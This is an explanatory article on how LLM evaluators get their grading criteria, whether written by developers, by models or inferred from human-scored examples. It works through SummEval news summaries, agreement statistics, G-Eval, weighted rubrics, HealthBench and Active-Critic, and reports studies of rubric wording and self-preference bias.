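# Developer-written criteria and criteria inferred from examples in LLM evaluation

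## What is an LLM evaluator, and where can its criteria come from?

An LLM evaluator, often called an LLM judge, is a large language model prompted to score, grade or compare pieces of text. The text is usually another language model's output, such as a summary, a chatbot's reply or a short story. Developers turned to these evaluators because older automatic measures mostly count the words an output shares with a human-written reference, which is a poor guide to quality when a question has many good answers. Human grading is another option, but it is slow, and *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put its cost at 10 to 20 times that of ChatGPT.

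Any grader needs criteria for what counts as good. A developer can list them in the prompt, or the model can infer them from a few outputs that people have already scored. The choice affects how closely the evaluator follows human judgement, how easily developers can apply it to a new task, and whether anyone can check its work one criterion at a time.

### What goes in and what comes out

An evaluator's prompt can have five parts. The task description says in a sentence or two what kind of text the evaluator is judging. The criteria are the qualities to judge, such as factual consistency. Criteria combined with instructions, scales or weights for applying them form a rubric. The scale sets the range of possible scores. Demonstrations are outputs that people have already judged, included to show the evaluator how to score. The fifth part is the output to judge, usually with its source material.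 Most prompts leave out at least one of these parts, sometimes the criteria.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three forms the result can take: a choice between two outputs, a numeric score for a single output, or a pass or fail on each criterion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, an overview for practitioners, recommends scoring outputs one at a time for fairly objective qualities, such as faithfulness to a source, and comparing pairs for subjective qualities, such as tone.

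### One news summary, four prompts

The standard test material for grading summaries is a dataset from before the current generation of models. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected the summaries that 16 systems had produced for the same 100 news articles, 1,600 in all. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- coherence: the sentences build into an organised whole;
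- consistency: every statement follows from the article;
- fluency: the individual sentences are well formed;
- relevance: the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

The raters gave no overall mark.

One of the articles reports that a guard slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. The experts gave one clean summary 5.0 on every criterion. A second summary, which reads smoothly but gets facts wrong, received 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. A third, which is accurate but repeats the word "camera" three times in a row, received 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Suppose a language model now has to grade the inaccurate summary.

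With **developer-written criteria**, the prompt might run:

> Grade this summary of a news article from 1 to 5 on each of the following. Consistency: the article supports every claim. Fluency: each sentence is grammatical. Coherence: the sentences fit together. Relevance: only important points appear. [Article] [Summary]

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* and G-Eval, a 2023 method, both used a prompt of this kind with SummEval's four qualities. In G-Eval, the model also writes out its evaluation steps before scoring.

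With **model-written criteria**, the developer supplies only the task and asks the model for the list:

> The task is to summarise news articles. Here is one article with one summary. List the criteria that a grader should use.

The answer then replaces the developer's definitions in the grading prompt. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, now an old model, a similar request for a wide range of tasks. For a brief description of a film genre, the model proposed creativity and tone, which human experts removed, and omitted conciseness, which they added. This procedure uses no human grades, so the list reflects the model's prediction of what people want from such a text.

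With **inferred criteria**, human grades are the starting point:

> Here are several articles, each with a summary and the score that people gave it. Work out what the task is and what the raters were looking for.

The resulting list again goes into the grading prompt. *Large Language Models Are Active Critics in NLG Evaluation* (Xu, Hu and Jiang, 2024) introduces a system of this type, Active-Critic, whose model derived eight criteria from SummEval. Coherence, fluency and relevance have the same names as SummEval's own criteria, accuracy covers roughly what SummEval calls consistency, and conciseness, coverage, clarity and engagement are new. A typical labelled example (an input and output with a human judgement) consisted of an article about an Iowa chiropractor who gave up his licence, a three-sentence summary, and a score of 88.33.

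SummEval has no overall ratings, but that number equals 53 out of 60 as a percentage, and 60 is the most that three experts can award across four criteria scored out of 5. The "overall" score was therefore very probably an average of the four criterion scores, which would mean that the hidden standard the model had to recover was the written one the experts used.

Criteria can be inferred from preferences and written comments as well as from scores. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives criteria from 70 preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same input and a label showing which is better. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from the comments that experts leave in the margins of a text.

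The last option is **demonstrations with no stated criteria**:

> [Article, summary, score] [Article, summary, score] [Article, summary, score] Now score this one. [Article] [Summary]

The human evidence is the same as for inferred criteria, but the model never has to put a standard into words. When no prompt states the criteria, *Auto-Rubric* describes them as latent in the model's weights. The guard summary may well get a sensible mark this way, but nobody can look up which of its faults lowered the mark.

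### Who supplies the criteria, and when they freeze

Where an evaluator's criteria come from is a separate question from when they stop changing, since criteria from any source can be fixed at any point. Papers in this area often contrast "fixed" or "pre-defined" criteria with "inferred" ones, which conflates the two questions.

Criteria can stay fixed or change whether they are inferred from examples or written by a developer or a model. Xu and colleagues took the prompts that Active-Critic had inferred from SummEval and used them unchanged on Newsroom, a different collection with 60 articles and summaries from seven systems. Developers revise the criteria they write. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed people grading model outputs and found that they needed criteria in order to grade, but had to grade in order to find out what their criteria were. One participant could refine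 a criterion only after grading several outputs. The paper calls the resulting changes criteria drift. Model-written criteria can be used for a whole task for months, or the model can write a new set for every request.

### How researchers test an evaluator

To test an evaluator, researchers compare its judgements with human ones, preferably held-out labels that were not used to build it. For scores, the usual measures are three correlation coefficients, which range from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's r measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Spearman's ρ compares ranks instead of scores. Kendall's τ is the number of output pairs that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

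Spearman correlation is easy to calculate by hand. Fabbri and colleagues print five summaries with their expert ratings. Three are the summaries about the guard, and the other two are poor reference summaries from the original news data, one about a footballer and one about a military plane. The second column below averages the experts' scores on the four criteria. The evaluator's scores are invented.

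| Summary | Experts' mean | Expert rank | Evaluator's score | Evaluator rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, clean | 5.00 | 1 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard, repetitive | 3.58 | 2 | 60 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Guard, inaccurate | 3.28 | 3 | 85 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Footballer | 3.08 | 4 | 70 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Plane | 2.25 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Here d is the difference between the two ranks. With n outputs and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 6 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

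The other measures give different numbers for the same table, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it. The five summaries make ten pairs, and the evaluator reverses two of them, both involving the repetitive summary. Kendall's τ is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60, while Pearson's r is 0.81 and the share of pairs in the right order is 80%. The spread can be wider in practice. *Beyond One Path* (2026) checked one evaluator against human scores on 888 comparisons and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.56, a Spearman correlation of 0.54 and pairwise agreement of 0.84.

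For preference pairs, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the evaluator picks the output that people preferred. Random guessing gets about half of them right. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including the leading ones as of April 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons between chatbot answers. The models matched the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance alone does not seem to explain a gap this large, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a κ of 0.70. Ties are a likely cause, because the percentages leave out pairs that the experts called even, and κ probably counts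 them.

All these measures treat the human labels as the standard, but those labels can be unreliable. In SummEval, the correlation between the experts' scores and the crowd workers' scores was close to zero. Even the experts agreed poorly at first, with a coefficient of 0.41, which rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers formed a general impression of each summary and let it influence all four scores. A later multilingual project, *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), dropped two of the four criteria because its annotators could hardly tell them apart and their agreement was around zero.

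### Why the same score can hide different reasons

The experts' scores average 3.28 for the inaccurate guard summary and 3.58 for the repetitive one. An evaluator could give both 3.4, very close to the experts on each, without detecting any false statements. The invented evaluator in the table is worse, despite a respectable ρ of 0.70. It ranks the inaccurate summary second of five and the accurate but repetitive one fourth, which suggests that it penalizes clumsy wording much more than error.

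Something similar happens with strong models and real experts. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but their written criticisms were more often about missing comparisons with baseline methods, while the human reviewers' were more often about computational cost. People also differ from each other in this way. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes gave an answer the same score but justified it differently, one saying that the information was out of date and another that the answer was incomplete.

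So a high correlation on overall scores is evidence that an evaluator will rank similar outputs much as the raters did. Finding out whether it used the raters' criteria requires comparing scores on each criterion, or testing it on outputs that different criteria would rank differently, such as the two flawed guard summaries.

### The case for inferring criteria, and the reply

Xu and colleagues built Active-Critic in answer to a complaint about developer-written prompts. Such prompts, they argue, hold the evaluator to the developer's expectations, whereas human raters often apply standards that they have never written down. These standards also vary with the user. A news editor may care most that a summary is true, a commuter that it is short. A list drawn up before anyone has looked at real judgements may miss what matters to either of them, and *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points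 out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. (It might apply one unprompted, but nobody could rely on that.)

People also differ in how they interpret the same criteria. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used a dataset in which raters had both scored responses on separate criteria and picked an overall winner. They declared a winner only when one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This verdict contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it was computed from that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it was computed from the average scores of other raters. The criteria and the rule were the same both times, so a better list of criteria, whoever writes it, would not by itself remove the disagreement.

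Defenders of explicit lists of criteria reply that people can read a list, dispute it and enforce it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as the specification of a measuring instrument, so changing the rubric creates a different evaluator even if the model stays the same. In the paper's example, a rubric that asks only for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers accepts a fluent reply with an invented 60-day return window, although the shop's policy for electronics is 30 days. Because the rubric is text, someone can find the weak wording and fix it.

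This reply is weakest on enforcement. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) gave four older models a rubric with five criteria. The models' own criterion scores left about 55% of the variation in their overall verdicts unexplained. Newer models can follow instructions far more closely. Pan and colleagues gave reasoning models the criterion scores and an explicit rule for combining them, and the models broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgements on cases where the criteria conflicted. But many rubrics contain no such rule. If one answer is more complete and the other is shorter, and the rubric doesn't specify which counts for more, either verdict is compatible with it.

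The rest of the reply counts mainly against bare demonstrations, because once the model has written inferred criteria down, a developer can read and edit them like any others. But nobody decided on the inferred criteria, which describe what a particular group of raters rewarded. SummEval's experts and crowd workers rated the same 1,600 summaries and their ratings were unrelated, so criteria inferred from one group could differ a good deal from those inferred from the other, and someone would still have to choose whose labels to use.

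## How does evaluation with developer-written criteria work, and how much does the wording matter?

Most evaluators with developer-written criteria follow one of two designs. Some ask the model for a score on a scale, and G-Eval is the standard example. Others give the model a list of pass-or-fail criteria and use a short formula to turn its verdicts into a score.

### G-Eval: scoring on a scale

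G-Eval grades one criterion at a time. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, describe the procedure for scoring the coherence of a news summary:

1. The developer writes a task introduction, which tells the model that it will receive one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric.
2. The developer defines the criterion, here coherence in much the same sense as in SummEval, and sets a scale from 1 to 5.
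3. The developer adds the heading "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes the steps. For coherence it wrote three: find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5.
4. The developer puts the introduction, the definition and the steps in front of an article and its summary, and the model fills in a score.
5. A program averages the possible scores, weighting each one by the probability that the model assigns to it.

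The final score is Σ p(s) × s, where s runs over the possible scores and p(s) is the probability of each. If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the final score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. For a slightly worse summary, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 3.8. Both summaries would get a 4 if the evaluator reported only its most likely score. GPT-4 did not output its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead. For example, four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s would also give 4.1.

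Even in this early design, the model writes part of the standard. The developer's definition of coherence covers only organisation, but the second step the model wrote includes checking whether the summary covers the article's main points, which counts as relevance in SummEval. A well-organised summary that leaves out something important could therefore lose marks for coherence, so developers need to read any steps the model writes.

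On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the experts. The best earlier evaluator, a smaller model trained for the purpose, reached 0.474, and the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L reached 0.165. Removing the model-written steps lowered G-Eval's correlation only to 0.500, and removing the averaging lowered it only to 0.502. Averaging helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. By Kendall's τ, averaging seemed to hurt GPT-4, which scored 0.446 without it and 0.418 with it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many ties between the whole-number scores given without averaging, which their calculation counted neither for nor against the evaluator. They never removed the definition of the criterion, so their results don't show how much the developer's wording mattered.

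### Weighted pass-or-fail rubrics

With a pass-or-fail rubric, the model decides only whether an output meets each criterion. The developer gives every criterion a weight, and the score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

A criterion with a negative weight describes something the output should avoid, so meeting it lowers the score. The table shows an invented rubric and invented verdicts for the two flawed summaries of the article about the guard.

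| Criterion | Weight | Inaccurate summary | Repetitive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a guard slipped on a manhole cover | +5 | met | met |
| Says that it happened outside Buckingham Palace | +3 | met | met |
| Has no more than 60 words | +2 | met | met |
| Makes a claim that the article contradicts | −6 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | (5 + 3 + 2 − 6) / 10 = **0.4** | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = **1.0** |

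The denominator excludes the negative weight, so an output that meets every positive criterion and avoids every fault scores 1. Here the repetitive summary gets full marks because no criterion covers repetition. Adding a criterion for repetition with a weight of −3 would lower its score to 0.7.

The formula can also give a negative score. A summary that meets only the length limit and contains a false claim gets (2 − 6) / 10 = −0.4. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, raises negative scores to 0. This keeps the scale simple but hides differences between bad outputs. If the same summary also broke the length limit, it would score −0.6 by the formula, but *Autorubric* would give both versions 0.

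Autorubric sends each criterion to the model in a separate call, to stop a strong impression on one criterion from affecting the verdicts on the others. The model can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the framework on student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 pass-or-fail criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched the graders on 78.0% of 819 held-out decisions when given only the written criteria. Adding five graded answers to the prompt raised this to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 others wrong.

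### HealthBench: criteria from 262 physicians

The best-known large rubric collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test chatbots on medical conversations. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct pass-or-fail criteria, and 262 physicians took part in the project. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34, called consensus criteria, recur across many.

To validate the grading, physicians judged chatbot answers against the consensus criteria, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with those of its grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The grader achieved a macro F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts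 that are right with the share of truly met criteria it finds. Physicians marked about 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored only 0.709, but it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

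Borgohain and Mariathas found little room to reduce this disagreement through better wording. The criterion being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and more value-laden wording caused only slightly more disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation itself had a larger effect, multiplying the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

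The physicians' verdicts used to validate HealthBench's grading cover only the 34 consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's grading prompt and GPT-4.1 to assess 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria involved, 35,028, or 85%, each applied to only one conversation. The macro F1 of 0.709 is direct evidence only about the other 15%. Conversation-specific criteria may be easier to grade, since they often name a specific fact, but the published validation doesn't test that.

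### When detailed wording helps

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) measured the effect of wording directly, though with models that are now old. Each model scored the same outputs under three levels of instruction. The generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, the next prompt added the name of a criterion, and the full rubric also defined the criterion and described what each score meant. The tests used eight datasets with 34 criteria in total. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores for four of the models, then averages across models for two of the datasets.

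| | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Stories (TheNextChapter) | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the name of the criterion accounted for nearly the whole gain, and the definition and score descriptions added 0.001. The model evidently had a serviceable idea of "coherence" or "fluency" already. On SummEval, the researchers did slightly better without asking for a score at all. They measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a model finds a text, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.408. (Only the open models could supply this figure, so the comparison is not exact.)

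The full rubric helped most in evaluating stories, where the criteria are less standard. In the story dataset, for example, "logicality" means how consistent a story is with common sense, which a model could hardly infer from the word alone.

The evidence for detailed criteria is much stronger in medical grading. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) graded a correct answer and a plausible false one to each of 490 medical questions, using rubrics of increasing specificity. The least specific was a single general rubric, handwritten for all questions, and the most specific were model-written rubrics that listed the facts to expect. With the general rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. The gap between strong and weak graders narrowed as the rubrics became more specific.

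Most of the benefit came from criteria that named a fact to check. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the correct answer scored higher than the false one, counting a tie as half. With the most specific rubrics, this figure was 0.792 for the hardest false answers. It fell to 0.662 when they removed the fact-checking criteria, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, the model that wrote these rubrics had access to the reference information for each question, which is an unusual advantage.

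Together, the two experiments suggest that extra wording helps when it gives the evaluator information it lacks, which may include the correct dose of a drug but rarely includes a definition of fluency.

Specific criteria are less useful for catching errors that nobody foresaw. Without looking at the criteria, Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged answers from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 altered HealthBench answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Adding criteria for known types of error caught more of them, but someone had to anticipate those errors first, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers.

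### Expert knowledge as an aid to direct comparison

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rubrics help an evaluator choose between two answers to a research question. The model gpt-4.1-mini wrote about 160,000 criteria for 21,400 questions, drawing partly on survey articles by researchers in 75 fields. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the value of putting expert knowledge into criteria, but little evidence about who should write them.

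Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, compared answers to questions from eight fields and agreed with one another on 84% of comparisons. An evaluator that picked the better answer directly fell 12.7 percentage points short of that. Yifei and colleagues then added rubric scores to its direct verdict. The evaluator compared the answers twice, in opposite orders, and an answer earned 4 points for each win. Each answer also earned 0 to 4 points for how well it covered each of up to eight criteria.

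Suppose answer A wins both direct comparisons, which is worth 8 points, and gets 14 points for coverage, while answer B gets 20 for coverage. A wins by 22 to 20. If B had earned 23 for coverage, it would have won despite losing both direct comparisons. Combining the scores this way narrowed the gap to human agreement by about a quarter, to 9.6 points, a useful gain that still left the evaluator well short of the experts. Its coverage ratings differed from the experts' by only 0.11 points on average, but they were more extreme. It rated a criterion as completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts.

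### Examples, separate calls and adding up

Developers must also decide how to present the criteria. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several options on school essays and on chatbots' responses to instructions. They used two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, as raters and measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's τ. The table compares presenting the same criteria all in one call, each in its own call, and each in its own call with three scored examples and extra context.

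| Task and model | One call | Separate calls | Separate, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, word choice, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Essay 1, word choice, Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Essay 6, content, GPT-4o | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Separate calls made a large difference on the instruction task, where the evaluator had to answer a series of yes-or-no questions. When it received all the questions at once, it strongly favored "yes". On the essays, the effect was smaller and sometimes reversed. Examples and context improved GPT-4o's agreement on every essay criterion but lowered Llama's on several. The researchers added the examples and context together, so their effects can't be separated.

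More examples were not always better either. The original instructions for giving an essay an overall score included 10 to 18 sample essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the first essay task from 0.437 to 0.387, but raised it on the sixth from 0.629 to 0.644. Only the first task's samples came with explanations of their scores, so the explanations may have been what helped.

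Splitting a judgement into parts did not reliably improve agreement. It helped on the first essay task, which had complicated instructions for the overall score, but not consistently on the two simpler ones. On the instruction task, agreement between GPT-4o and people was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for separate yes-or-no answers. These figures compare different human judgements, so they don't prove that the single score is better. Huynh and colleagues suspect that counting the "yes" answers loses information because some requirements matter more than others. A weighted rubric is meant to solve this problem, if the developer knows the right weights.

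Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, derived the weights from human scores instead. They turned SummEval's four criteria into checklists of yes-or-no questions, had four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer them, and trained a small statistical model to predict the experts' scores from the answers. With conventional scoring prompts from earlier research, any two models' scores differed by about 0.6 points on average on the 5-point scale. With the checklists and the trained model, the average difference fell below 0.2.

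Some of that improvement may arise because a model trained to minimise its errors tends to predict scores near the average, which makes the scores more likely to agree. But the predictions were also closer to the experts' scores on all four criteria. Simply counting the "yes" answers did worse than the conventional prompt on coherence. So even current models can give different scores under the same written criterion, and a checklist improves accuracy only if its answers are combined sensibly.

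### Do evaluators respond to the answer or to the criterion?

All of this assumes that the evaluator checks the output against the criterion, which Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, grade answers against criteria from HealthBench and from a benchmark of research questions. They then trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The classifier beat chance on both benchmarks, with some scores above 0.8, where chance was roughly 0.5.

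On its own, this result is weak evidence of a fault. A criterion that demands an obscure detail will usually go unmet, so even a perfect evaluator would produce this pattern. Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench show the same pattern. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the identity of the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether physicians marked it as met.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. For 493 HealthBench conversations, they had another model write one answer that met a given criterion and one that violated it. Qwen's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they kept the answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criteria, the verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

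The test with reversed criteria is less convincing than the test with paired answers, because reversing a criterion should sometimes leave the verdict unchanged. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". The test with paired answers also has a weakness, since a small model wrote the pairs and some may not have differed as intended. It shows that a weak evaluator's verdicts can depend very little on the answers it grades, but it provides little evidence about current leading models. Developers can easily repeat this test on their own evaluator with a few dozen answers that they know to be good or bad.

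### Self-preference under pass-or-fail criteria

Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above those by professional writers, even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries. They suggested that a model might apply the same standard of quality when writing and grading. Strict pass-or-fail criteria should leave less room for this bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this with 12 models that graded their own and one another's outputs. Two of the benchmarks had criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a test that code must pass, so the correct verdicts were known. The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the evaluator wrongly passed them. If an evaluator passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of those by unrelated models, its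 self-preference ratio is 1.5, where 1 means no bias.

On the coding benchmark, most of the ratios were clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but its verdicts there were 97% accurate, so the ratio compares two small error rates. The ratio mostly stayed high when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, which suggests that strong models' mistakes being harder to spot is not the whole explanation. On the benchmark of simple instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically reliable.

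HealthBench has no programmatic answer key, so the researchers compared each evaluator with the majority verdict of five models. GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no bias towards themselves. A 4-point increase could easily change the ranking of the leading models.

The wording and subject of a criterion somewhat affected self-preference. Evaluators favoured their own outputs more on negatively weighted criteria, and more on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. Grading each criterion in a separate call slightly increased self-preference compared with grading them all at once, although separate calls had helped a lot on Huynh and colleagues' instruction task. Taking the majority verdict of several models reduced the bias but did not remove it.

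## How does a model infer the task and the criteria from labelled examples?

A model reads labelled examples and proposes criteria, and some procedure then tests those criteria against the labels. Most methods propose criteria with a fairly simple prompt but differ much more in how they test them. Without a good test, nobody can tell whether the criteria describe the raters' judgments or only the model's default standards for good writing.

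### Active-Critic: from scored examples to a list of criteria

Xu and colleagues start with N labelled examples, D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ)}, where xᵢ is a source text, yᵢ is an output and rᵢ is its human score. They assume that the raters applied hidden criteria C = {c₁, …, c_k}. Active-Critic has to produce a task description T and its own list of criteria, Ĉ = {ĉ₁, …, ĉ_m}. It then uses both to give any new output a score r̂ and a written explanation ê. The procedure has six steps:

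1. The model reads a batch of five examples with their scores and writes observations about them. It also sees its earlier observations, and it can answer "COMPLETE" if they need no additions.
2. From the observations, the model names the type of task and describes how the source and the output are related.
3. The model lists ten aspects of quality for that type of task, each with a definition.
4. The model looks over the lists from all the batches and keeps between four and ten criteria.
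5. For each output to be judged, the model scores every criterion from 0 to 100 and explains each score.
6. The model reads these scores and gives an overall score from 0 to 100, again with an explanation.

Xu and colleagues call steps 1 to 4 task inference and steps 5 and 6 scoring alignment. They tested a coarser version without step 5, in which the model sees the criteria but gives only an overall score. Even in the full version, the model scores all the criteria in a single call, unlike in G-Eval.

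The experiments used 25% of each benchmark's data to build the evaluator and the other 75% to test it. For SummEval, 400 summaries were available for building. Far fewer shape the criteria, because the model writes at most five lists and can stop early. If each list comes from one batch, at most 25 scored summaries contribute to the final eight criteria. The models used, including GPT-4 and the small open model Orca2-13B, are now old.

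### The search for demonstrations

The prompts in steps 5 and 6 also contain demonstrations, and this is where the rest of the labelled data comes in. A program tries different random sets of demonstrations, has the model score the labelled examples with each set, and compares the results with the human scores. It measures the match by adding three correlation coefficients:

Q(r̂, r) = Pearson(r̂, r) + Spearman(r̂, r) + Kendall(r̂, r)

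Here r̂ is the list of the model's overall scores and r is the list of human scores. The program keeps the set of demonstrations with the highest Q:

D*demo = argmax Q(r̂, r), over the sets Ddemo ⊂ D that it tried.

Q is 2.11 for the invented evaluator in the table of five summaries above. Suppose a different set of demonstrations led it to score the same summaries 95, 80, 75, 70 and 50, in the order of the table. The ranking would then match the experts' exactly, and the Pearson correlation would be 0.97. Q would rise to 2.97 out of a possible 3, so the program would choose the second set of demonstrations.

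The search runs for 11 rounds with DSPy, a software library for optimising prompts. Prompts for SummEval and Topical-Chat (a set of chatbot dialogues) contain three demonstrations each. The other two benchmarks, one of short stories and one of sentences generated from restaurant data, have shorter texts, and their prompts contain eight demonstrations each.

This objective contains only overall scores, and the search changes only the demonstrations. The criteria are fixed before the search begins, so a criterion that the raters never cared about stays on the list. The demonstrations also do not supply human scores for the individual criteria. In the example prompt that Xu and colleagues print, one demonstration contains criterion scores and explanations that Active-Critic generated, and the other has only a human overall score.

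### Eight criteria against four

Judging by their definitions, Active-Critic's eight criteria for SummEval seem to differ less from the benchmark's own criteria than Xu and colleagues suggest. Their paper presents four of the eight as nuances missing from the benchmark's list.

| SummEval's criterion | Closest inferred criteria |
|---|---|
| Coherence: the sentences build into an organised whole | Coherence: the main points follow logically and connect clearly |
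| Consistency: the source supports every statement | Accuracy: the summary reflects the source's main points and details faithfully |
| Fluency: no formatting problems, capitalisation errors or ungrammatical sentences | Fluency: the language is readable and natural, with smooth transitions. Clarity: the wording is clear and precise |
| Relevance: only important information appears | Relevance: only pertinent information appears. Coverage: nothing crucial is missing. Conciseness: the summary is succinct |
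| No equivalent | Engagement: the summary captivates the reader |

Coverage and conciseness are mostly parts of what SummEval treats as relevance, and clarity is hard to separate from fluency. Engagement is the only clearly new criterion, and it has the least support in the data because the experts never scored it. If the overall score is an average of the four scores they did give, engagement did not directly contribute to the score the model had to explain. It could still help predict that score if engaging summaries also tend to be fluent and well organised.

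In the paper's sample output, Active-Critic gave the summary about the Iowa chiropractor an overall score of 90, close to the experts' 88.33. Its criterion scores included 90 for coherence, 95 for engagement and 85 for coverage, with the explanation that the summary omits no crucial information. But the article opens with the accusation that the man accepted sex as payment and performed exorcisms on patients, and the summary's most obvious gap is that it refers only to "his misdeeds".

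### How much of the list comes from the scores?

The prompts let the model draw heavily on its general knowledge. The human scores can influence the criteria only through the observations in step 1, where Xu and colleagues ask for "trends that hold for most or all of the samples". Such trends describe what the summaries have in common. To find out what the raters rewarded, the model would have to compare high-scoring summaries with low-scoring ones. It may do this because the prompt mentions evaluation criteria as a possible subject, but no instruction requires it.

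The model's task description for SummEval suggests that the model was looking for common features. According to the description, the summaries accurately reflect the main points of their sources. Some don't, such as the inaccurate guard summary, so the model seems to have described what summaries are supposed to do.

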